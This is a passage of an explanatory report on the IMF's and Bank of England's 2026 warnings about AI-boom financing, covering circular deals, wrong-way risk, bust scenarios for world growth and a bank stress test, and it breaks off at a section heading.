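IMF staff acknowledge that hedge funds also help markets in normal times, often keeping prices steadier by buying what others are keen to sell. *Hedge funds are not a source of systemic risk*, a paper from the hedge fund lobby group MFA, argues that even in the panic of March 2020, hedge funds often kept their positions in US government bonds or added to them, and that the largest sellers were mutual funds, pension funds and foreign official institutions. Peck, however, says hedge funds contributed to the turmoil by unwinding their bond trades, before the US central bank stepped in.

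Both accounts could be partly right, because some funds can be forced to sell while others buy. MFA has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point that other investors may sell more is reasonable, and in July 2026 Citadel, a hedge fund firm, bought what someone else was forced to sell. The next forced seller may not find such a buyer. Outsiders cannot easily check how much room the remaining funds have, since hedge funds are "inherently opaque" in the IMF's view, as Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026) reports.

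### Why debt worries the IMF more than it did in 2025

Gourinchas's reassurance in October 2025 depended on companies paying for the AI boom mostly with their own money. Shareholders lose money when a data centre fails, but if the company borrowed to build it, a bank, insurer or pension fund may lose money too, and may then lend less to everyone else. A boom with little debt could therefore end as the dot-com boom did, with large losses for shareholders but no banking crisis.

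That description may still be literally true of the largest companies. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Even if Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta sold all of these and repaid no older debt with the money, bonds would cover only about 40 per cent of the $740 billion they plan to invest. But bonds covered a much smaller share of investment two years ago, and the neoclouds and other weaker companies never had the profits to pay for their own expansion.

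Gourinchas's argument also dealt only with how companies paid for data centres, but borrowing by investors matters too. A company with no debt can have shareholders who borrowed to buy its shares. If its share price falls, those shareholders may get margin calls and their lenders may take losses, however healthy the company's accounts are. The growth in hedge fund positions, margin loans and single-stock leveraged funds would therefore have weakened his reassurance even if the hyperscalers had not issued any bonds.

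Other IMF staff sounded less relaxed that month, writing in the October 2025 stability report that calm markets were hiding some complacency and that vulnerabilities were growing in several parts of the financial system. By April 2026 they were warning that leveraged nonbanks might have to sell in a downturn, and that companies along the AI supply chain had come to rely on circular financing. The IMF's view seems to have changed gradually as the borrowing grew, and the October 2026 edition covered both companies' and investors' debts in one warning.

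The Bank of England reached similar conclusions in July 2026. According to Colliander, it drew attention to increased borrowing in stock markets and the AI giants' growing bond sales. The Financial Times' *IMF warns of emerging markets' exposure to 'flighty' hedge funds* reports that the Bank also found a small number of highly leveraged hedge funds following similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets, so trouble in one market could easily spread to others.

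In its Financial Stability Report of late November, the Bank said borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made stress in one area more likely to spread. It also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and thought they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

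The two institutions largely agree, but they probably looked at much of the same data, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings. The Bank's complaint about opacity does add something to the IMF's figures. If loans have passed through private credit funds, separate data-centre companies and derivatives, a lender may be unable to tell which borrowers are exposed to a failing AI company, and may cut off sound borrowers along with weak ones.

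## How AI companies finance one another

IMF managing director Georgieva (2026) notes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the money in circular financing often passes between hyperscalers and the developers of advanced AI models. Chip makers make similar deals. In the April 2026 edition, IMF staff named Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI among the companies involved.

### The 14 deals

For the October 2026 edition, IMF staff reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu report that investors invested about $300 billion in equity, alongside $650 billion of debt, in return for a promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Stan adds that hyperscalers led the investors, that the money went to financially weaker AI companies, and that the promised revenue will come from orders for services or chips.

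The companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promises. Stan does not say who owes the other $330 billion. Hyperscalers that borrowed to invest could owe some of it, as could separate companies set up to own data centres.

On these figures, the recipients have $620 billion of equity and debt and have promised $1.4 trillion of purchases. Even if they spent all $620 billion with their investors, they would still need $780 billion that they don't yet have, from customers or new investors. They would need more than that to pay staff and other suppliers. So most of the promised revenue cannot be the investors' own money coming back to them.

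By November, Georgieva estimated circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*. This is probably the October estimate, rounded or slightly updated, since $300 billion and $650 billion add up to $950 billion, of which 68 per cent is debt. Georgieva called the total relatively small but fast-growing. It is small compared with the world's stock and bond markets, but it exceeds the $740 billion that the four biggest spenders plan to invest this year.

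### A deal between Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced a deal of this kind. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It is unclear whether this is one of the IMF's 14 deals, because neither Vamvakidis and Wu nor Stan lists them.

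The table shows how companies normally record each step of such a deal.

| Step | Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia buy Anthropic shares | Both record an investment, not an expense | Records cash and new share capital, not revenue |
| Anthropic promises to buy $30bn of capacity | Microsoft adds it to its backlog of orders, but has no revenue yet | Has a commitment, but no expense yet |
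| Microsoft buys Nvidia chips | Nvidia records revenue on delivery; Microsoft spreads the cost over several years | No entry |
| Anthropic uses the capacity | Microsoft records revenue | Records an expense |
| Anthropic's value changes | Both may record a gain or loss on their shares | No entry |

If Nvidia invests a dollar in Anthropic, Anthropic can pay it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft can pay it back to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia then has a dollar of revenue and still owns its Anthropic shares. This is not improper if Nvidia delivered the chips and Anthropic used them. Nvidia's and Microsoft's investments could pay for at most half of Anthropic's computing order.

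Investing in a customer can still make the seller's accounts look better than offering a discount would. A discount would have lowered Nvidia's revenue from the start, while an investment may help to win the same business without reducing revenue. If the customer's shares later prove to be worth little, Nvidia will record that loss separately, perhaps years after the sale.

When a customer is doing well, a supplier that has invested in it can profit from both its sales to the customer and its stake. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in the third quarter of 2025. These gains can reverse quickly. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its shares fell below the offer price within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, December 2026). But by 4 December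 they were about 45 per cent above it (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, Fortune, December 2026).

### What the totals may count twice or leave out

Public disclosure is the only selection rule that Vamvakidis and Wu or Stan mention, so the 14 deals are best read as prominent cases. They cannot show what a typical AI deal looks like or what fraction of the industry's financing is circular.

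Adding up promises along a supply chain can count the same money twice. Suppose a developer promises to buy $30 billion of computing from a cloud company, which promises to spend $15 billion of that on chips. The promises total $45 billion, but the developer needs only $30 billion. Neither account says whether IMF staff removed such overlaps.

Announced investments can overlap too. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round that included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had already pledged, so adding the two announcements together would overstate the total. Many pledges are also for "up to" a certain amount, and the investor may pay less.

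The accounts also do not give the number of years over which the recipients must spend the $1.4 trillion. Spending it over four years, at $350 billion a year, would put far more pressure on them than spending it over ten, at $140 billion a year.

The totals leave out private deals and may also miss off-balance-sheet obligations. For example, a company might guarantee the debts of a separate data-centre business and have to pay only if that business fails. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls these obligations "shadow borrowing". The BIS also discussed circular financing in its 2026 annual report, according to razomua.media's *Five Companies Spend a Trillion Dollars on AI*.

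The errors run in both directions, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the IMF's.

### One disappointment, three losses

Wrong-way risk means that a firm has the most to lose from a trading partner when that partner is least able to pay. *Beware the pitfalls of right- and wrong-way risk* cites the derivatives industry's definition, in which a firm's exposure to a partner is "adversely correlated" with that partner's credit quality. An employee who puts all their savings into their employer's shares faces a similar problem, because they can lose their job and their savings in the same week.

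The IMF applies the term to circular deals because the investments lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired", as quoted by Stan. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called this a "triple whammy" at a press briefing. Stan, who takes the phrase from CNBC, does not name the three parts, but they are presumably the effects on revenue forecasts, stakes and debt that Vamvakidis and Wu describe.

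Suppose a chip maker owns $10 billion of shares in an AI developer and has also lent it $5 billion. The developer has promised to buy $40 billion of chips over four years. The developer's sales then fall short, and it cuts the order in half.

| What the chip maker loses | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its shares | The developer's shares fall by 60% | $6bn |
| Profit on lost orders | The chip maker earns 50 cents per dollar of sales | $10bn |
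| Value of its loan | The loan is now worth 70 cents on the dollar | $1.5bn |
| **Total** | | **$17.5bn** |

The lost orders would cost the supplier less if another customer bought the chips, but in a general AI downturn other customers would probably be cutting their orders too.

A risk manager who assesses the three losses separately might give each a 10 per cent chance. The chip maker's chance of suffering all three together would be 0.1 per cent if they were independent, but 10 per cent if the developer's poor sales caused all of them, because they would then always occur together.

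| | Independent losses | Losses with one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $1.75bn | $1.75bn |
| Chance of any loss | 27.1% | 10% |
| Chance of losing more than $10bn | 1.9% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all $17.5bn | 0.1% | 10% |

The average loss is the same in both columns, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the difference. A reserve of $10 billion would cover the losses about 98 per cent of the time if they were independent, but only 90 per cent if they had a single cause.

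The chip maker's shareholders could lose far more than $17.5 billion. Half of the $40 billion order is $5 billion of sales a year, or $2.5 billion of profit. If investors had valued that profit at 25 times its annual amount and now thought it was permanently lost, the company's market value would fall by $62.5 billion. The fall in the value of its stake would be small by comparison, so circular deals could deepen a correction mainly by lowering the profits investors expect from suppliers.

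A chip maker that has just lost money may then refuse to invest in the developer again, which leaves the developer with less to spend at its other suppliers. EconoTimes cites an estimate by UBS analyst Tim Arcuri that a pullback in Nvidia's financing could remove $50 billion or more from the system. Since a few recipients hold most of the financing and promises in the IMF's review, several suppliers may also be relying on the same customer.

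### Share prices around the circle

IMF staff had already looked for signs of circular financing in share prices for the April 2026 edition. They found that the market values of hyperscalers and other AI-related companies rose sharply after they announced deals with developers such as OpenAI during 2025. The staff took this as evidence that such deals can stretch valuations, but a supplier's shares should rise after a large order anyway if the customer can pay.

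The staff also studied seven listed companies at the centre of these deals: Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They removed the effect of movements in the wider American market, then simulated the companies' returns with different degrees of correlation. From early September to the end of December 2025, the seven companies returned about 12 per cent on average, and the staff attributed 7 percentage points of this to the shares reinforcing one another.

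In the IMF's simulations, stronger correlation raised returns further when the news was good and made the companies more vulnerable to a steep fall when it was bad.

The 7-point effect is weak evidence about the deals themselves, because all seven companies respond to the same news about AI and their shares could have moved together without any investments between them. The staff equate the effect with $40 billion on an average market value of about $2 trillion, but 7 per cent of $2 trillion is $140 billion. The percentage gives Intel as much weight as Nvidia, so a stronger effect at the smaller companies could explain the gap.

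### The case for circular deals

Suppliers have long financed their customers. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and makers of farm machinery lend to farmers. A supplier often understands the customer's business better than a bank does, and it can resell the equipment if the customer stops paying.

AI companies also finance one another because chips and data centres are scarce. A developer that has not reserved enough capacity may have to turn away paying users. A cloud company may not want to spend billions on a data centre without a firm order, and lenders will be more willing to fund construction if it has one. A deal that combines investment with a long-term order can solve both problems.

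Equity also makes the arrangement safer than loans alone would. A developer does not have to repay its shareholders after a bad year, and a large hyperscaler can afford to lose its stake. Microsoft, for example, pledged $5 billion to Anthropic and earned more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year. The $650 billion of debt in the IMF's review is more worrying, especially the part owed by weaker companies.

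If people and businesses outside the circle pay enough for AI, the revenue is as real as any other. In a January BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. They also noted that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. Much of this year's borrowing came after the bulletin was published.

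### Lucent and its customers

Telecom equipment makers made similar arguments for lending to their customers in the late 1990s. Demand for internet connections was growing fast, and young network companies needed equipment before they had enough subscribers to pay for it.

In 1998 Lucent, a large American equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which was building wireless broadband networks. Winstar used the credit to buy Lucent's equipment, and Lucent recorded the sales. Winstar still needed new money from investors to keep going, but investors lost enthusiasm for telecom companies after the dot-com bubble burst, and Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

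Lucent lost a major customer and much of the money it had lent. In 2009, a federal appeals court also upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy (*In re Winstar Communications*). The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent report higher sales. A supplier that controls its customer's credit can do this, and is strongly tempted to when its own shareholders expect rapid growth.

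The comparison is less alarming for today's hyperscalers, which have large profits from other businesses and hold part of their exposure as equity. AI developers also already have many paying users. The neoclouds look more like Winstar because they have heavy debts and depend on continued funding from investors.

### Telling a sound deal from a fragile one

The most useful thing to know about a deal is whether the customer can eventually pay for its orders without new money from investors. Each year's shortfall is:

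Shortfall = payments to suppliers + other costs − revenue from outside customers

Suppose a developer owes its suppliers $25 billion a year, has other costs of $8 billion and takes in $20 billion from outside customers. It starts with a shortfall of $13 billion. The table shows what happens if its costs stay the same and its revenue grows by 50 or 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Revenue at 50% growth | Shortfall | Revenue at 10% growth | Shortfall |
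|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | $13bn | $20bn | $13bn |
| 2 | $30bn | $3bn | $22bn | $11bn |
| 3 | $45bn | None ($12bn surplus) | $24.2bn | $8.8bn |

If the developer grows quickly, it needs $16 billion from investors and can then support itself. If it grows slowly, it needs $32.8 billion over three years and is still losing money at the end. The contract and the developer's first-year accounts could be identical in both cases.

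Payments from outside customers are good evidence of demand when they come out of an ordinary budget, such as a hospital's or an insurer's. They are much weaker evidence when the customer is a start-up spending money from the same hyperscalers, because its spending could stop when theirs does.

How fragile a deal is also depends on its terms. An investment looks more reasonable if independent investors have recently paid a similar price for the shares. A supplier is safer if it can easily rent the capacity to someone else, and lenders are safer if the customer's contract lasts at least as long as the loan. If a data centre has a ten-year loan but its only tenant has signed for five years, repayment depends on finding a tenant for the other five.

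Outsiders usually cannot check all of this, because companies rarely publish their contracts in full and often combine sales to customers they have financed with other sales in their reports. Anthropic's listing should make at least one large customer easier to examine, since public companies have to publish regular accounts.

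## What a fall would do to the world economy

World growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower if the AI boom turned into a bust, under a scenario in the IMF's autumn forecasts reported by 凤凰AI研究院's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A loss of 1.3 points would be about $1.6 trillion of output in a world economy that produces very roughly $120 trillion a year. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was.

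A crash in share prices lowers output even though it doesn't damage factories or data centres. Households spend less, companies cancel investments, lenders charge higher interest, and the countries that make chips and servers lose orders. Georgieva said that a slowdown in the AI industry "would be felt across the world", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

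### The forecast that a correction would upset

The IMF's central forecast, or baseline, is that the world economy will grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after growing by 3.5 per cent in 2025. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) points out that the IMF also expected 3.1 per cent for 2026 in October 2025. A war and an investment boom have since pushed the forecast in opposite directions.

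The war has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimates that the closure by itself would have cut world growth this year by 0.9 percentage points (Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026)). The loss is now about 0.3 points because Gulf producers found other routes, other countries pumped more, and governments and companies drew on their oil stocks. The world also uses less oil per dollar of output than it once did. Without these adjustments, IMF staff said at the press conference, growth this year would be 2.5 per cent instead of 3.1 (ThaiPublica's *IMF ชี้เศรษฐกิจโลกฟื้นตัวแกร่ง แต่ใกล้ขีดจำกัด* (2026)).

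The IMF credits AI investment with offsetting only the part of the energy shock that remained after the energy market's own adjustments had offset about two-thirds of it. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the small upgrade since July largely to AI infrastructure, but does not give the IMF's estimate of how much AI investment adds to world growth in total. That estimate would be the best single guide to how much growth a bust could remove.

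Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF's baseline forecasts already assume the boom in AI demand will moderate, and that oil and gas shipments through Hormuz will resume by March. If hyperscalers' budgets only grow more slowly, the outcome may be no worse than the IMF expects. A correction would do damage to the extent that spending fell short of the slower growth already assumed.

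Growth has also come to depend on fewer countries. In October, 32 economies accounted for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF cut its forecasts for nearly half of all economies. The economies that did best tended to be suppliers of AI hardware that are not badly exposed to energy prices.

### Households spend less

The wealth effect is the change in people's spending when their assets gain or lose value. Economists usually express it in cents per dollar:

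Change in yearly spending = m × change in wealth

If households lose $10 trillion on their shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they will spend $300 billion less a year, a little under 1 per cent of American output. The cut would be $200 billion at 2 cents and $500 billion at 5 cents. At 3 cents, a saver whose retirement account drops from $500,000 to $400,000 would spend $3,000 less a year.

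The best-known recent estimate for the United States is that people spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. It comes from *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021), which compared American counties whose residents owned different amounts of shares. When the stock market rose, employment and pay increased more in the counties with more share wealth, but only in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, and not in manufacturers that sold to the rest of the country. This suggests that the extra jobs came from residents' spending and not from some other advantage of wealthy counties.

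Households differ widely from this average. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) used detailed Swedish records of who owned which shares. It found that people in the less wealthy half of the population spent about 23 per cent of their unrealised gains, while those in the wealthiest 30 per cent spent about 3 per cent. Rich households own most shares, so the overall response is close to theirs. But if many people of modest means have bought AI shares during the boom, spending could fall by more than the usual 3 cents for each dollar lost.

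In an October 2025 essay for The Economist, *The crash that could torch $35trn of wealth*, Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated the effects of a present-day crash on the scale of the dot-com bust. American households would lose more than $20 trillion. That would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and overall economic growth by about 2 points, before any fall in investment. Americans spend around $21 trillion a year, so Gopinath's figures imply that households would spend between 3 and 4 cents less per dollar of wealth lost, in line with the county estimate. The projected slowdown is severe because of the size of the loss and doesn't depend on people panicking.

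The effect could plausibly be smaller. AI shares have risen so fast that many owners may not have increased their spending yet, in which case they would have no extra spending to cut. A 30 per cent fall would only return some of them to where they were a year or two ago. However, the IMF seems to think that much of the extra spending has already begun. Vamvakidis said at the October launch that American and AI-related assets were currently supporting the world economy through wealth effects, according to 金融界.

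### Companies build less

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of its output each year (凤凰AI研究院). That would be a bigger investment than the railways, the electricity grid or the internet.

Economic growth depends on whether investment is rising as well as on how high it is. If AI investment rises from 2 to 3 per cent of output in a year, it adds about one percentage point to spending growth. If it stays at 3 per cent the following year, it adds almost nothing, even though just as much construction is under way. If it falls back to 2 per cent, it subtracts a point.

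A collapse in AI investment would hurt American growth less than the headline spending suggests, because other countries would bear some of the loss. Suppose an American company plans to spend $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers. The full $100 million would count as American investment, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate American output, so the project would add only $40 million to output. If the company cancelled the project, the United States would lose that $40 million and foreign suppliers would lose up to $60 million.

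The later effects would also reach the United States. Electricians who wire data centres might be out of work for some months and spend less in local shops. Power companies might shelve new generating plants. But a fall could also free electricity, land and skilled labour that the AI boom is using, and some other companies could then go ahead with projects they had put off because of the cost.

The long-run loss to the economy depends on how useful the cancelled data centres would have been. Georgieva wrote that AI could raise world growth by around half a percentage point a year over the next decade. After ten years, that would make the world economy about 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. If a crash delayed useful investment by several years, the lost productivity could cost more than the recession. The long-run loss would be small if the crash only stopped companies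 from building capacity that nobody needed.

### Credit becomes scarcer

A manufacturer with no connection to AI might plan to borrow $50 million for a new plant that should return 8 per cent a year. The plant is worth building at an interest rate of 7 per cent, but not at the 9 per cent that lenders might demand after losses on AI. If the manufacturer cancels the plant, builders and equipment suppliers lose the work.

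During the week of the Bangkok meetings, bonds issued by CoreWeave, a large neocloud, lost value, and two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to list on the stock market, blaming volatile conditions. These are small examples, all from AI businesses, of how funding can start to dry up. The wider economy would suffer if lenders also turned away sound borrowers in other industries, because the lenders had lost money or because forced sales by leveraged investors had raised borrowing costs generally.

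The largest companies are the least likely to need rescuing. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said that the big hyperscalers entered this boom with plenty of cash. That cash protects their lenders for a while, but a hyperscaler that can pay its debts can still cancel half of next year's orders.

Central banks normally respond to a crash by lowering interest rates, which makes credit cheaper again. They may be slower to do so this time because of inflation. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 per cent in 2026, and it doesn't expect core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) to return to 2 per cent in the United States and the euro area until mid-2028. A bust would reduce inflation by weakening demand, so central banks would probably have some room to cut rates, though they would have less than in 2001, when inflation was much lower.

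### Asia loses its orders

South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to figures from the data company CEIC cited by 凤凰AI研究院. If South Korea's exports returned to their level of a year earlier, they would fall by about 44 per cent. Nobody expects all of that growth to vanish, but part of it probably reflects higher prices for memory chips, not larger volumes, and prices can drop within weeks, before any factory reduces its output.

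If a few American companies postponed their data centres, suppliers of chips and other AI equipment would not find enough buyers elsewhere to take it all. The IMF calculates that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imports of this equipment. Net demand subtracts what a country exports, because South Korea and others buy many components to make finished parts for sale abroad.

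Strong exports have also concealed weak consumer spending in much of Asia. A bad year for exporters does more damage to an economy that relies mainly on exports than to one with confident consumers.

Expensive oil would make the damage worse. The IMF's regional winners have AI exports and either limited exposure to the oil shock or enough AI income to pay for expensive oil. The hardest-hit countries import energy and sell little to the AI industry. South Korea and Japan import nearly all their oil. If AI orders collapsed while oil still cost about $90 a barrel, they would lose income that has protected them from the oil shock and move closer to the second group.

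But export figures can exaggerate the damage. If a Mexican factory imports $80 worth of chips and other parts and sells the finished server for $100, Mexico's exports rise by $100 but its output rises by only $20. The other $80 counts as output in the countries that made the parts. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts how technology exports from South Korea and Taiwan create value in other economies. A fall in those exports would spread losses to the same economies. A Japanese chemical company that supplies Korean chip makers could lose sales even if it had never dealt with an American data centre.

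The IMF raised its growth forecasts for hardware suppliers including Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, so a fall could also spread through trade to countries that few investors associate with AI.

Asian stock markets are also exposed. On 13 October, the day of the IMF's warning, South Korea's main index fell by as much as 7 per cent and closed 5.5 per cent lower. One day's trading is weak evidence about the economy, but the fall is consistent with IMF staff's finding that the region's advanced economies are highly sensitive to AI shares. A Korean household could lose savings in the same month that the local chip factory cut overtime.

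### Europe loses on its investments

The IMF expects the United Kingdom and the euro area to suffer less than Asia. Both sell less equipment to the AI industry, and their stock markets contain fewer AI companies. But their economies are also growing more slowly than Asia's. The IMF forecasts growth of 1.1 per cent for the euro area this year and 1.3 per cent for the United Kingdom, so a fairly small shock could bring either close to a standstill.

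European savers own many American shares, often through pension funds and insurers. Rising share prices increase foreign exposure to American assets even when investors abroad buy nothing, so the record exposure does not necessarily mean that they have been buying heavily.

Gopinath estimates that in a crash like the dot-com bust, investors outside the United States would lose more than $15 trillion, or about 20 per cent of the rest of the world's yearly output. In the dot-com bust they lost around $2 trillion, or about $4 trillion in today's money.

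The dollar's exchange rate could add to these losses or reduce them. Suppose a European pension fund holds €40 million of American shares, and those shares fall by 30 per cent. If the dollar also falls by 10 per cent against the euro, the shares are worth €25.2 million and the fund has lost €14.8 million. If the dollar instead rises by 10 per cent, as it tends to when frightened investors want safe assets, the loss is only €9.2 million. In the IMF's pessimistic AI scenario the dollar weakens, so foreign investors would lose the protection that a stronger dollar gave many of them in the 2008 crisis.

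A weaker dollar would have some benefits. American exporters would find it easier to sell abroad, and governments and companies in poorer countries would find their dollar debts easier to repay.

These losses would probably affect European spending slowly. European households keep less of their wealth in shares than American ones do, and a worker with a promised pension may not notice for years that the fund behind it has shrunk. The employer might feel the effect sooner if it has to pay more into the fund, leaving it less to invest.

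Poor countries own few AI shares and make little AI equipment, yet in the pessimistic scenario growth is lower in rich and poor countries alike. Poor countries would most likely suffer indirectly, because demand for raw materials falls when the world economy weakens, and nervous investors lend less to governments they consider risky. Countries that import oil would get some relief, because a slowdown tends to make oil cheaper. For a country with high debts and a large fuel bill, it is hard to predict which effect would be greater.

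### The IMF's scenarios

The IMF also publishes calculations of what would happen if important assumptions behind its baseline projection turned out to be wrong. In the October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, these calculations are in Box 1.2, "Risk Assessment Surrounding the Baseline Projection". The box has a table of results for a "Commodity and Bond Market Scenario" and charts comparing the effects of several scenarios on output and other variables. The AI scenarios are probably part of the same exercise.

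凤凰AI研究院 describes three of them:

| Scenario | What happens to AI | What happens to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Companies adopt it widely and become more productive | Strong growth with inflation under control |
| Bottlenecks | It works as hoped, but chip makers and others cannot keep up with demand | Higher inflation and interest rates and weaker growth at first, with the productivity gains arriving later |
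| Bust | It disappoints, or AI companies earn far less than expected | Lower American investment, lower Asian exports, a plunge in shares and a weaker dollar |

The IMF added that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could destroy confidence in the technology. Share prices could then collapse even if AI companies had been meeting their profit forecasts.

Investors have paid too little attention to the bottleneck scenario, in which AI succeeds but interest rates rise. Higher rates tend to hurt AI shares, so someone who is right about AI's usefulness could still lose money for several years. Georgieva similarly said at the meetings that some turbulence would be hard to avoid even if the benefits eventually came, because people tend to expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run.

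The figure of 1.3 points is much larger than the IMF's January 2026 estimate that a moderate correction in AI shares, combined with tighter financial conditions, would reduce world growth by about 0.4 points. The IMF also warned that month that lower expectations for AI could reduce investment and cause an abrupt market correction (PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*). By July it considered the risks to its forecasts more balanced than in April, but they still included a fall in financial markets (IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026)).

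The January calculation was for a moderate correction, while the October scenario is a bust in which investment, exports and shares all fall, so the larger October number does not mean that the danger tripled between those months. The two numbers are better read as a range, from a few tenths of a point if the trouble stays mostly in the stock market to more than a full point if the boom ends.

### How believable is 1.3 points?

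凤凰AI研究院's summary doesn't identify the model behind the scenario or give the size of the fall in share prices or investment that the IMF assumed. It gives results only for 2028, and none for individual regions. A rough calculation can still show what kind of shock would be needed.

The $300 billion fall in household spending from the earlier example is about 0.25 per cent of world output. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI infrastructure will cost an average of about $1.4 trillion a year. Cutting that by a third would remove a little under $500 billion, or another 0.4 per cent of world output. The two falls total about 0.65 per cent, half the IMF's figure.

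The other half could come from a larger fall in shares, deeper cuts in investment, or the later effects on credit, jobs and confidence, none of which requires extreme assumptions. If losses match Gopinath's estimate of $20 trillion for American households and $15 trillion for foreigners, and foreigners cut their spending as much as Americans do, the wealth effect alone could approach 0.9 per cent of world output. The bust implied by the IMF's figure is therefore severe but not far-fetched.

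The comparison slightly understates the severity. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power when it calculates world growth, which puts the value of a haircut in India closer to that of one in New York than market exchange rates do. On this basis the United States makes up around 15 per cent of the world economy, compared with about a quarter at market exchange rates. If American growth fell by 2 points and nothing changed elsewhere, the IMF's measure of world growth would drop by only 0.3 points. A fall of 1.3 points must therefore involve large losses in many other countries.

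IMF staff used their G20 Model, which represents the world's largest economies and the trade between them, for the risk box in earlier editions. If they used it again, it would be good for estimating how a cut in American investment would affect Asian exporters, and how households and central banks would respond. Models of this kind are weaker on financial panics. Economists typically enter the fall in share prices and the rise in borrowing costs as assumptions, and the model does not calculate how much further forced sales would push prices down.

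Economists can allow for forced sales and circular financing by assuming a bigger fall in share prices, but they have to choose how much bigger. A model with one typical technology company cannot show what happens when a particular developer fails and three of its suppliers are also its shareholders. If the IMF based its assumptions on earlier crashes, in which these links were weaker, it could underestimate the economic damage.

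The estimate could also be too high. Companies have coped with the energy shock much better than a simple calculation suggested, by finding new routes and suppliers. After an AI bust, some would find other uses for cheap chips and idle engineers. Governments might also respond more forcefully than the IMF assumed, despite their debts.

The most serious omission may be a combination of shocks. The scenario with its own table in Box 1.2 combines trouble in commodity and bond markets, while the press account of the AI bust does not mention a rise in bond yields. Readers cannot simply add the two scenarios together, because an AI bust on its own might well lower yields. In most slumps, investors move their money into government bonds and yields fall, which makes mortgages and business loans cheaper and limits the damage. But if investors were already worried about American public debt, they might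 sell bonds along with shares, making borrowing more expensive just as households and companies were cutting back. The fall in the dollar in the IMF's scenario would be consistent with some investors leaving American assets altogether.

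## How banks fare in the IMF's stress test

IMF staff tested the world's banks against an AI correction combined with rising bond yields. The banks as a group lost some capital but still had enough. However, Vamvakidis and Wu report that banks with 22 per cent of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require.

A stress test calculates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined crisis. The IMF's Global Stress Test applies the same method to many banks at once. The October 2023 version covered about 900 banks in 29 countries. Vamvakidis and Wu do not say how many banks the 2026 version covered.

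### How much capital a bank has

A bank's capital is what would be left for its shareholders if it sold everything it owns and repaid its depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are safe as long as some capital remains. The best kind, common equity tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of profits the bank has kept and money shareholders paid for ordinary shares.

The CET1 ratio is this capital as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk. Under a typical set of weights, a $100 loan to a company might count as $100, a $100 mortgage as $35 and a $100 government bond as nothing.

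Colliander reports that in the IMF's stress test, the banks' combined ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to around 11.5 per cent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and capital of 130 has a ratio of 13 per cent. If it loses 15, more than a tenth of its capital, it has 115 left and its ratio drops to 11.5 per cent.

### From the scenario to a loss

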